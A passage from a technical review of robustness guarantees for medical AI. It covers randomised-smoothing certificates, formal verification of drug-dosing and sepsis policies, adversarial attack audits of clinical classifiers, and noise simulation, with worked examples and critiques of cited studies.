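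These scores leave out the pixels on which the method abstained, which make up 12% of pixels in the last row of the table. Laousy and colleagues note that the abstentions around the clavicles grow with the noise, so the outline is probably less useful than the score suggests. The radii are also small for images of this size. A change of 0.67 spread evenly over 512 by 512 pixels alters each pixel by a third of a grey level.

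### PromptSmooth and later medical work

Medical vision-language models match images with written descriptions such as "an X-ray image of a pneumonia patient". They are trained mostly on clean images, and retraining them on noisy ones takes large amounts of data and computing. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) left the model unchanged and tuned only the prompt, replacing the words around the class name with a few lists of numbers. These were tuned first on noisy versions of 16 labelled images per class, and again at the time of use on 100 noisy copies of the test image. The second step needs no label, and pushes the model towards one confident answer across all the noisy copies.

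The next table shows certified accuracy on 500 images of colon tissue in nine classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per certificate.

| Radius | Diffusion denoiser | Prompts tuned in advance | Prompts tuned again on the test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.0% | 52.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 26.4% | 48.4% |
| 1.5 | 16.0% | 17.6% | 45.6% |

The certificates in the last column are doubtful, although its results look best. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues compares the votes of one fixed classifier on two nearby images. If the prompts depend on the test image, a slightly different image gets different prompts and therefore a different classifier, so the theorem no longer applies. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that methods which adapt during use can be hard to analyse rigorously, though a 2024 technique, adaptive randomised smoothing,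 allows some adaptation with a proof. With only the prompts tuned in advance, PromptSmooth has a clear advantage at small radii and almost none at 1.0 and above. PromptSmooth took 1.9 seconds to certify each image, compared with 4 minutes and 40 seconds for the diffusion denoiser.

The X-ray results are weaker still. On a three-class pneumonia dataset, the full method had an ordinary accuracy of 34.6% and a certified accuracy of 33.4% at a radius of 0.5. On a two-class COVID dataset, the figures were 53.0% and 52.8%. A model that gave nearly every X-ray the same answer would have similar accuracies if the classes were of similar size.

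Two later medical papers do not certify individual patients' diagnoses. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) describe smoothing for a model that answers questions about medical images, but they report results from attacks, not certificates. They call certification computationally demanding for large models and its use on realistic medical workloads an open problem.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) concerns the model's confidence, which doctors may rely on as much as the diagnosis. It groups images by confidence and bounds how far each group's average confidence can drift from its share of correct answers when every image changes by up to 0.1. The bound relies on the slope of the confidence at each image, which only approximates how the confidence changes nearby. For vision transformers, 90% to 99% of the bounds held on test data similar to the data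 used to set them. On three datasets of organ images where the two sets of data differed, as few as 23% of another model's bounds held. A bound that fails this often is an estimate and not a certificate, and even a valid one would describe a group of images rather than a single image.

### Running cost

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, a hospital with 500 X-rays a day would need more than 15 hours of computing daily. One remedy is to stop sampling once the radius is clear enough. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on small colour photographs. The methods used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average instead of the full 10,000, a modest saving.

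Training a second network, a *surrogate*, to predict the result of the vote from one pass over the clean image saves more computation, but it risks overestimating the radius. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024), an early surrogate overestimated the radius for about a fifth of test images, by 27% to 37% on average.

RRISE adds a safety margin δ, which Park and colleagues set by conformal prediction from the surrogate's errors on held-out images. They subtract δ from the vote share predicted for a new image, then calculate the radius from the result. If the surrogate predicts 97% and δ is 4 percentage points, they use 93%, which gives a radius of 0.37 at σ = 0.25. One pass through the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 through the original model. On four collections of ordinary images, the share of test images that were correctly classified and certified at any radius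 was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from full voting.

The surrogate gives a weaker guarantee than full voting. In their main results, Park and colleagues allowed both methods a total error rate of 25%, though they also tested rates down to 1%. The surrogate's rate is an average over images, whereas with full voting each patient's certificate has its own small chance of error. A second vote with fresh noise would probably expose a mistake in full voting, but the surrogate makes the same mistake every time it is given the same image. As with other conformal methods, the surrogate's mistakes could all fall on one kind of patient. A new scanner would also require a new margin.

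Preparing the surrogate also requires many real votes. RRISE needed less total computation than full voting after 50,000 to 100,000 images, and less than the early-stopping methods after about 200,000. At 500 X-rays a day, the hospital would wait 100 to 200 days before RRISE used less computation than full voting.

The fast substitute in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* has the same kind of average guarantee. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, it needed 51 model runs per image, 50 of them to choose the answer, and certified 56% of images. Standard smoothing needed 2,000 runs and certified 70%. Using the full certificate when the substitute did not certify an image raised the share to 72%, at an average of 829 runs. This share can exceed the standard 70% because the substitute may certify some images wrongly, up to a limit that the experiment set at 5% of all images. The error rate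 can exceed that limit in a rare class, where a hospital would least want errors.

### Certificates that count only harmful errors

An ordinary certificate treats all flips alike, but confusing two cancers that need the same operation does less harm than calling a cancer benign. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, let the user list the cost of each possible error and then certify only against errors that have a cost. They start from a more general form of the radius:

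R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the vote share of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. For a cost-sensitive radius, p_B is instead the largest vote share among classes that would be costly mistakes. Suppose that, with σ = 0.25, the model labels 70% of noisy copies of a skin photograph "melanoma", 25% another skin cancer and 5% "benign". The ordinary radius is 0.15. If only "benign" counts as a costly error, the radius is 0.27. If the image changes by between 0.15 and 0.27, the smoothed prediction may switch to the other cancer but can't switch to "benign".

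Xin and colleagues also trained models to enlarge these radii, and report better protection against costly errors, including on medical images, with little loss of overall accuracy. In their definition, which errors count as costly depends on the true diagnosis, and the radius is zero if the model's answer is wrong. The true diagnosis is unknown while the patient is waiting for a result. A hospital could therefore promise that a "melanoma" answer will not turn into "benign" after a small change to the image, but it couldn't promise to catch a melanoma that the model has already called benign.

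### False certificates and misleading averages

Cullen and colleagues point out that wrong answers can get certificates too. A classifier that gave every image the same answer with a vote share of 75% would certify them all, at a radius of 0.17 for σ = 0.25. Even an image that someone has already tampered with can get a certificate.

Rounding can also make a certificate false. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but software rounds every number. This leaves faint traces in each noisy copy, and a classifier can be built to identify the original image from them. In 2022 Voráček and Hein constructed an example in which standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although a change of 0.8 changed the classifier's answer. They also produced false certificates for small photographs. Their repaired procedure, which accounts for rounding, runs at almost the same speed and gave matching certificates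 for the ordinary classifiers they tested, so there is little reason to use the unrepaired version in a clinic.

Some researchers are trying to get larger radii from the same votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses more exact confidence intervals and adds a limit on how fast the original classifier can change, which rules out the worst case in the proof. This limit must be known, so the method can't be used with every classifier.

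A higher average radius may not help the patients who need it most. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also found that training methods which raise the average consistently make models less robust on hard images. Under the radius formula, a small improvement on an easy image can raise the average more than a large improvement on a hard one. At σ = 0.25, raising the vote share of an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.19 to its radius. Raising a hard image from 40% to 60% adds only 0.06, but it gives that patient a certificate where there was none. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting how the vote shares are distributed across images. Certified accuracy is less easily distorted by a few huge radii, but a figure of 49% at a radius of 0.5 doesn't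 show whether a particular patient's image is among the 49%. A doctor can get the radius for that image from the votes on it.

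## Formal verification of dosing and treatment models

*Formal verification* analyses a network's calculations to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The property may be that a diagnosis stays the same, as in an ordinary robustness certificate, or that a dose never exceeds a safe maximum. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, relies on sampling a model's answers, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

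### How a solver covers every input

Suppose a tiny network sets a drug dose from one input x, the patient's drug level relative to its target, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The network has a single *ReLU* unit, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0:

dose = 3 − 2x + ReLU(x)

The hospital wants a proof that the dose never exceeds 5.5 units. *Interval propagation* carries the whole range of x through the calculation, one operation at a time.

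1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, 3 − 2x lies between 1 and 5.
2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The dose therefore lies between 1 and 6.

The upper bound of 6 is above 5.5, so this proof attempt fails. No patient would actually get a dose of 6, because 3 − 2x reaches 5 only at x = −1 and the ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that intervals do not capture how quantities depend on one another. Interval bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so an upper bound of 5.4 would have been a valid proof.

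An exact method splits the problem at the point where the ReLU switches on. If x is negative, the ReLU gives 0 and the dose is 3 − 2x, which is at most 5. Otherwise, the dose is 3 − x, which is at most 3. The dose therefore never exceeds 5, which proves the property. In a larger network, the solver searches each case for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. It either finds one or proves the property by showing that every case leads to a contradiction.

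Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 40 give over a trillion. Albarghouthi describes Reluplex, an algorithm that delays splitting into cases for as long as it can, though its worst case is still exponential. If interval propagation shows that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, that unit needs no split.

Small clinical networks are easier to verify. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified an antibiotic controller with five inputs and 192 hidden units in *Vancomycert*. A network that outlines the lungs on an X-ray has thousands of inputs and needs a proof for the label of every pixel. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* that existing exact and interval-style methods do not scale to such networks.

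However, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Sirman and colleagues put the limit of their solver, Marabou, at 68 million units. But in *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) gave Marabou ten minutes per question on handwritten digits, and it ran out of time on more than 75% of questions for networks with over 100 hidden units.

### An antibiotic controller

Vancomycin treats severe infections, but too much can damage the kidneys. The controller in *Vancomycert* chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's blood drug level, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Sirman and colleagues proved that its doses never push the drug level above a set safety limit, however long treatment lasts.

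Their model of the body is a single compartment that absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ. A dose D adds the following amount to the drug level after time t:

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here V is the volume through which the drug appears to spread. The added amount rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. Since elimination is proportional to the drug level, the contributions of separate doses add up.

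For a patient with kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the peak comes after 2.6 hours, and each 100 mg adds at most 1.55 mg/L. If the safety limit is 40 mg/L and the current level is 20 mg/L, any dose up to 1,290 mg is safe. At a current level of 35 mg/L, the maximum is about 320 mg.

The solver checks this one-step property of the network:

current level + peak contribution of the chosen dose ≤ safety limit

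The property must hold for every starting level up to the limit. For a given patient, the peak contribution is a constant times the dose, so the property is linear and Marabou can check it. Four steps extend the property to unlimited time.

1. At a dosing time, the drug level is c, which is no higher than the limit.
2. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, because the dosing interval is at least as long as the time to peak. Their combined contribution can only fall from c.
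3. The new dose adds at most the limit minus c.
4. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dosing time, when the same argument applies again.

Sirman and colleagues checked this argument in Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) describe the general approach, which is to prove a property of the network alone and then prove that any controller with that property keeps the whole system safe. Tools that track the network and the body together over time usually cover only a limited period, because their approximation errors build up at each step.

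A clinician or a separate model supplies kₐ, kₑ, V and the safety limit for each patient, and the solver checks the network against those values. The proof covers ranges of the other inputs: ages 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) instead covers many patients with one proof for insulin dosing, using an explicit formula rather than a neural network. The proof guarantees safe glucose levels for every patient whose parameters lie within a stated set, even with worst-case meals and estimation errors.

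The vancomycin controller is a demonstration, and nobody has shown that it treats infections well. Sirman and colleagues trained it on 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a rule-based imitation of a clinician. They did not evaluate its dosing, and a controller that gave everyone a trace of the drug would pass the same safety check. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

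The proof itself has two gaps. First, the theorem's total drug level includes only the controller's own doses, so any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is not counted after that. The four-step argument would cover that drug too, as long as its level is already falling. Second, Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in the solver or in the translation between the two programs could make the proof invalid.

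### Sepsis treatment from patient records

Sepsis treatment involves the whole course of an illness, whereas dosing an antibiotic requires a model of only one drug. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a published model built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The model groups patients' conditions into 716 states, each described by 47 averaged features such as blood pressure and laboratory values. At each step, a policy selects one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The probabilities of moving from one state to another under each treatment come from the records.

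COOL-MC, a verification program, calculates the exact probability of an outcome in such a model. In a small example from Gross, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a second state, from which 80% of patients survive. Overall survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. Another treatment leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so 32% survive. Repeating this calculation over all states gives the best and worst results that any policy could achieve.

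| Outcome in the sepsis model | Best possible policy | Worst possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| Survival without severe organ failure | 46.7% | 29.9% |
| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |

Gross also trained a neural network to choose treatments, first by copying the best policy and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Its survival rate matched the maximum of 87.5%, but in 93.4% of states the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced its decision more than any other input. The network may have learned to continue the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That approach could fail wherever past doses and present condition are less closely linked than in these records.

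These probabilities are exact for the model, but they aren't a guarantee for an individual patient. The 87.5% is an average over everyone admitted. The check also ran the network only on the average features of each state. A real patient's values fall between those averages, where a slightly different blood pressure might change the treatment. COOL-MC can test altered measurements, but Gross did not do so in this study. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and the sepsis model's creators warn against using it to guide care.

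### Networks that are easier to verify

Another approach changes the network to make proofs easier. Baninajjar and colleagues set as many of a trained network's weights as possible to zero, one layer at a time, while keeping its predictions the same on a validation set. With fewer connections, the errors in interval-style bounds have less chance to grow.

On 1,800 questions about a small digit classifier, Marabou proved the original network robust in 41 cases and the sparse one in 1,237. In 269 of those 1,237 cases, it had found a counterexample for the original, so the sparse network was more robust as well as easier to verify.

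Baninajjar and colleagues also tested two medical uses, with a separate network for each patient. For 23 people with epilepsy, networks that detect seizures from brain recordings had up to 24 times as many verified samples after the change, but average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. For 14 people with irregular heartbeats, the networks had up to 34 times as many verified samples, and accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.0%. Large increases like these can still leave most samples unverified. On one digit network, the share of verified images rose 44-fold, but only from 0.5% to 22%.

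For large medical images, the available tools still rely on sampling. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verification toolbox that handles networks for outlining lungs on X-rays only in a probabilistic mode. Hashemi and colleagues developed the method behind this mode and tested it on lung and retinal images. The method applies random changes to an image and bounds where most of the outputs fall, which gives a statistical guarantee like those from conformal prediction. In an object-detection example, 9,230 samples supported a claim about 99.9% of random changes, with 99.9% confidence.

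*NNV3* includes no medical results in its evaluation. Its method for three-dimensional data could in principle apply to CT scans, but Tumlin and colleagues tested it on four-frame videos of digits, where it verified seven of ten. The toolbox does not yet support attention layers, so it can't verify most language models.

Exact methods aren't always the best choice, even for small networks. On 20 questions about aircraft collision avoidance, the exact method in *NNV3* proved the property in eight and reached the 15-minute time limit on nine. The approximate method proved ten, averaging 0.7 seconds per question.

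### What a proof assumes

The main objection to all these results is that a proof covers only the stated property, inputs and model of the patient. In the vancomycin example, the proof allows a dose of 1,290 mg at a level of 20 mg/L, assuming that the patient's volume V is 50 litres. If V is actually 35 litres, that dose would raise the level to 48.5 mg/L, well above the limit of 40. If V is right but the blood test reads 20 when the true level is 24, the same dose could raise it to 44.

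Defenders of formal verification can reply that each assumption is written down, so a hospital can check it. This reply is strongest for the input ranges, because software can compare every patient's values with the ranges in the proof and defer to a clinician if a value, such as a white cell count of 25,000, falls outside them.

The proof can account for measurement error. If readings can be off by up to 4 mg/L, the controller would have to use a limit of 36 mg/L and give no dose when the reading is already above that. Daggitt and colleagues do something similar for a simulated car in a crosswind, where the proof allows for a position sensor that is off by up to 0.25 units.

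The patient model is harder to check in time, because a blood test may reveal that V was wrong only after the patient has had the first dose. The hospital could instead assume the smallest plausible volume. If that is 35 litres, the maximum dose at a level of 20 falls from 1,290 to about 900 mg. A patient whose volume is actually 50 litres would then peak at 34 mg/L and may get too little of the drug to clear the infection.

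The reply is weakest when the property omits a requirement, such as a limit on underdosing, because the solver checks only the property it is given. Once the requirement is added, the same method can often check it. In the 50-litre example, at least 6 mg/L of the original 20 remains after 12 hours, and each 100 mg of the new dose leaves another 0.67 mg/L. To keep the level above 10 mg/L until the next dose, the controller must give at least 600 mg. Any dose between 600 and 1,290 mg then meets both requirements. The new condition is also linear in the dose, so Marabou could check it too.

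## Attack experiments: the smallest change that alters a prediction

An attack searches for a small change that flips the decision for one patient, and the size of any such change is an upper bound on that patient's robustness radius. Attacks work on networks far too large for formal verification because they only have to find one such change, without ruling out all the others.

### How the search works

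Most attacks follow the *gradient*, the rate at which the model's error rises as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel whose total change exceeds a set limit.

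For a linear risk score, a single step gives the worst change exactly, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network the gradient varies, and a single step can overshoot the region where the prediction changes. Suppose that, along the chosen direction, an X-ray's label changes from "pneumonia" to "normal" at a distance of 0.02 and changes back at 0.03. A single step of 0.025 lands where the label is "normal", but a single step of 0.04 lands where it is "pneumonia" again, so the attack misses the change at 0.02.

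A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the decision is stable. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three accurate image classifiers in two ways. The direct attack took 20 steps along the classifier's own gradient, changing each pixel by at most 0.02. The transferred attack used changes calculated on a separately trained network of the same design, as an outsider without access to the classifier would have to.

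| Task | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, transferred attack | Accuracy, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Collapsed lung, chest X-rays | 94.9% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Melanoma, skin photographs | 87.6% | 37.9% | 0% |

The direct attack defeated the classifier on every skin photograph. An auditor who ran only the transferred attack might have concluded that 37.9% of the photographs were safe from changes of this size.

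### Fixed limits and measured distances

These were *fixed-budget tests*, which check whether a change no larger than a stated size flips the decision. Every correct prediction flipped, so all those radii are at most 0.02. But we can't rank the patients by radius, because one patient's decision may flip at 0.001 and another's at 0.019.

A *minimum-distance test* measures how far the input has to move before the decision flips. The usual procedure, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023), is to enlarge the change gradually until the prediction changes, then record the distance. This distance is a per-instance metric because it is measured for each patient. A series of fixed-budget tests can give a rougher estimate of it if the auditor records the smallest budget at which each patient's decision flipped. Jung and Szyller treat a flip at a smaller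 size as a more severe failure, and measure separately how widespread the failures are.

A stable prediction can still be wrong, so *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the distance negative when the original prediction was wrong and the change would correct it.

A better search may find a shorter distance, but the ranking of patients by distance seems to depend less on the search than the distances themselves do. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023), different attack methods ranked inputs in almost the same order. Methods with a common weakness could still agree on a wrong ranking. The number of steps an attack takes is a poor substitute for distance. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports that images at similar distances from the decision boundary can need quite different numbers of steps.

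### Sensitive hours in intensive-care records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used a search for small changes to find weak points in individual patients' records. They had 37,559 intensive-care records, each with 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours, and a neural network that predicted death in hospital. For each patient, the search minimised

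max(score of current prediction − score of opposite prediction, 0) + λ × total change

The first term reaches zero when the prediction flips. The second penalises the total change, so most entries stay the same. A larger λ gives fewer but larger changes. Sun and colleagues tried several values of λ, and the distances they report come from the result that best balanced the largest single change against the share of entries changed.

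For one patient whom the network predicted would survive, raising the carbon dioxide reading and lowering the creatinine and sodium readings changed the prediction to death. In two example patients, raising the sodium reading from about eight hours before the prediction moved the prediction towards survival, while raising the reading from the final hour moved it towards death. Across all patients, predictions of survival were most sensitive to changes in sodium and carbon dioxide, and predictions of death to changes in creatinine and sodium. Both were least, or nearly least, sensitive to changes in body temperature.

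For more than half of the patients whose survival the network correctly predicted, changing about 3% of the record's entries (roughly 27 of 912) was enough to change the prediction to death, with no entry changed by more than 0.15 of that measurement's range. Changes that turned a prediction of death into one of survival were harder to find. However, Sun and colleagues filled gaps in each record with the average of the patient's other values, so some of the "sensitive" entries may be values that nobody measured and that a nurse therefore can't recheck.

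*SurvAttack* (2024) applies a similar idea to models that rank patients by urgency. It alters the medical codes in a patient's history and favours changes that are hard to notice and clinically meaningful.

### Smooth changes to heart tracings

A search can also find inputs that no patient could produce. Standard attacks on electrocardiograms (ECGs) add square-edged jumps that a heart does not generate. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, instead restricted the search to smooth changes by averaging each change over neighbouring moments in the tracing.

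One experiment tested smooth changes to single-lead ECGs, the kind a smartwatch records, on a network that sorts them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The network was 88% accurate on the three rhythm classes. The changes altered its prediction for 74% of the test tracings it had classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 altered tracings with their originals and, on average, put 246.5 pairs in the same class. They could pick out the altered tracing 62% of the time, compared with 95% for the standard attack. The experiment used a fixed limit on the size of the changes, so we can't tell from the 74% which patients were closest to a wrong diagnosis.

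### Audits from 2026

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) attacked a chest X-ray model that distinguishes COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They ran the single-step attack at 14 sizes on 150 test images, 50 from each class. At the smallest size, 0.021 per pixel, the number of correctly classified images fell from 134 (89.3%) to 93 (62.0%).

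The sample is large enough to establish a big drop, since the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 54.2% to 69.8%, but it is too small to compare the classes. Gabriel and Yusuf find the fall for normal lungs, from 78% to 42%, the most alarming. With 50 images, the true figure after the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and the normal class lost only four more correct predictions than the COVID-19 class. They trained the model on 600 images, which it learned perfectly, so it may be more fragile than a model trained on the full collection of 85,318.

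The audit gives little information about individual images. An image that flipped has a radius between 0 and 0.021. The 93 images that stayed correct have no upper bound at this size, and the search may have missed flips in some of them. We know it missed some at the next size, because accuracy rose to 64.0% when the limit doubled to 0.043. Accuracy under the worst change can't rise with the limit, since a larger limit also allows every smaller change. At least three images therefore had a flip within 0.043 that the single step jumped over. Gabriel and Yusuf could have recorded the smallest size at which each image flipped, which would have given an upper bound for every image that flipped at any size.

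They also tested two quick defences. Blurring the altered images reduced accuracy further, to 34.7%. A majority vote over five mirrored or shifted copies raised accuracy to 72.7%, but the changes had been designed to cause errors in the model without the vote, and an attack designed against the vote might reduce accuracy more.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that the share of successful attacks is a poor measure on its own. They ran 3,500 experiments combining seven attacks, seven networks, four medical image collections and five limits on the size of the change. Raising the limit 16-fold hardly affected the success rate, which stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for direct attacks on convolutional networks. The single-step attack succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with at least 97.7% for five multi-step attacks.

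Curl and colleagues' conclusion is right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They used networks trained on everyday photographs, did not retrain them on medical images, and counted any misclassified image as a success for the attack. A network that has never learned the diagnoses will misclassify many images before anyone alters them, so the high, flat success rates may have little to do with changed diagnoses.

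Suppose attacks limited to a change of 8/255 flip the predictions of each of two models for 95% of patients. If most of the flips require a change of 1/255 in one model and 7/255 in the other, the first model is far more fragile, even though the attack success rates are the same.

Audits like these are becoming cheap. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a written specification and models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, for less than a dollar per run, while GPT-4o completed 11. The resulting security score depends partly on the number of steps needed to reach the decision boundary, averaged over 50 starting points, so it can miss patients who are only a step or two away.

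### Can confidence identify the fragile patients?

Attacking the model for every new patient takes time, so a hospital might want a warning sign that is quicker to compute. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested the *logit margin*, the gap between the model's two highest class scores, as such a sign. The team used 32 classifiers of everyday photographs, all trained to resist attacks, and measured how small a change could flip the prediction for 10,000 images.

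The rank correlation between margin and distance was between 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of the classifiers, and 0.28 and 0.43 in the other two. A correlation of 0.75 means the two measures put about seven out of eight pairs of images in the same order. A hospital using this margin to catch 95% of the images that flip within 8/255 would also flag 12% to 33% of the stable images in the 30 classifiers, and about 83% in the other two. The hospital would have to attack a sample of images first to find out which kind of classifier it had.

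The method also needs a model whose predictions are stable on some images. Without special training, a network's predictions may not be stable on any, as in the direct attacks by Finlayson and colleagues. Under those attacks, the classifiers' confidence in their wrong answers averaged 100%, so high confidence is not evidence that an image is unaltered.

There is little clinical evidence. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin to flag fragile cases among 143 lung cancer slides. On validation data, it reports a correlation of 0.64 between the margin and a measure based on the network's internal features, not with distances found by an attack. Sun and colleagues expect uncertain mortality predictions to flip more easily, but report no correlation. Their curve of attack success against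 the size of the change is the closest any of these clinical studies comes to a distribution of radii across patients. None of the studies compares rare conditions with common ones, so it is unknown whether patients with rare diseases get more fragile predictions.

### Does the worst change matter without an attacker?

The main objection to attack experiments is that hospitals rarely face attackers and the worst change may never happen by accident. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues accept much of this in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). They write that adversarial noise has "near-zero probability of occurring by chance", and that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care.

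A linear model shows why chance is so unlikely to produce the worst change. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on all 50,176 pixels of an X-ray, some raising it and others lowering it. An attack moves every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score only 1/√50,176, or 1/224, as far. The pattern of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Gabriel and Yusuf argue that clinical models may already be in danger because scanner differences and image compression cause changes as large as 0.021, but size alone can't establish that. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) likewise notes that image features that are fragile under attack aren't necessarily fragile under blur or compression.

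Han and colleagues argue that harmful changes are not rare. They added random noise to one altered ECG 1,000 times, smoothed the results, and found that the network misclassified all 1,000. This suggests that the region of wrong answers is wide, but the altered ECG was already misclassified, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary noise would make the network misclassify an unaltered one.

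The objection is much weaker for models with few inputs. If two inputs are equally weighted, random changes typically move the score about 70% as far as the worst change. By the same reasoning, they would move it only about a fifth as far for the 27 or so entries that Sun and colleagues changed. Patient A in the earlier risk-score example had a radius of 0.10, and ordinary measurement error flipped the decision about 17% of the time. A short attack distance is therefore a more useful warning for a risk score than for an X-ray.

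Defenders also point out that the search can find weak points even if nobody is attacking. Sun and colleagues suggest using it to decide which laboratory tests to repeat and how often. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) uses it to find the regions of a scan to which a model is most sensitive.

Finlayson and colleagues also reply that some people have reasons to manipulate these models. In the United States, billing codes help determine whether an insurer pays, and they say that billing for more expensive services than the patient received is rampant. They cite advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers are likely to refuse that combination. The advice is to list the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. This small change can lead an insurer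 to pay a claim it would otherwise have refused, even though every code on the claim is true.

Images could become targets in the same way. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a model called it malignant, a dishonest clinic could alter the photograph. It could also choose moles on which experts disagree, to make the fraud harder to detect. Here it doesn't matter how rarely the change would occur by chance, because the attacker chooses both the patient and the change.

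Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera or scanner captures it, so that investigators can detect later alterations. The fingerprint would not reveal manipulation before capture, such as a clinic holding the camera at an angle that fools the model.

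## Simulation of realistic changes in measurements, images and wording

A simulation, unlike an attack, draws changes at random from those that ordinary care produces, such as a second blood sample or a blurred slide, and measures how often they change the model's decision for a given patient. This rate estimates the probabilistic robustness of that decision.

### Estimates from random draws

To test one patient, draw n changes at random, run the model on each altered input and divide the number of unchanged decisions by n. If the true share is p, the estimate has a standard error of

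√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimated flip rate is at most 5 percentage points, when the true rate is 50%. Patient A in the earlier risk-score example, whose decision flips about 17% of the time under measurement error, would show about 17 flips, with a standard error of 3.8. A hundred draws can't reliably distinguish a flip rate of 8% from one of 5%, since a patient with a true rate of 8% shows five or fewer flips in 18% of such tests. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing patient A's from 3.8 percentage points to 0.5 takes about 5,600 draws. That takes almost no computation for a risk score, but a lot for a language model that reads a whole brain scan each time.

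More draws don't help if the simulated changes are unrealistic. The 17% flip rate is based on patient A's two inputs varying independently. If both inputs always rise and fall together, as they might when a blood sample partly dries out, the flip rate is 24%. If one input rises whenever the other falls by the same amount, their effects nearly cancel and the decision practically never flips. Each input varies by the same amount in all three cases.

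### Natural variation in blood tests

Two blood samples from the same healthy person give different results, partly because the body fluctuates and partly because no instrument is perfectly precise. Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, simulated this variation to see how it affects diagnostic models. They took the size of the variation from studies that sample the same people several times over a period and test each sample at least twice. Differences between tests of the same sample measure the instrument's variation, and the remaining variation comes from the body.

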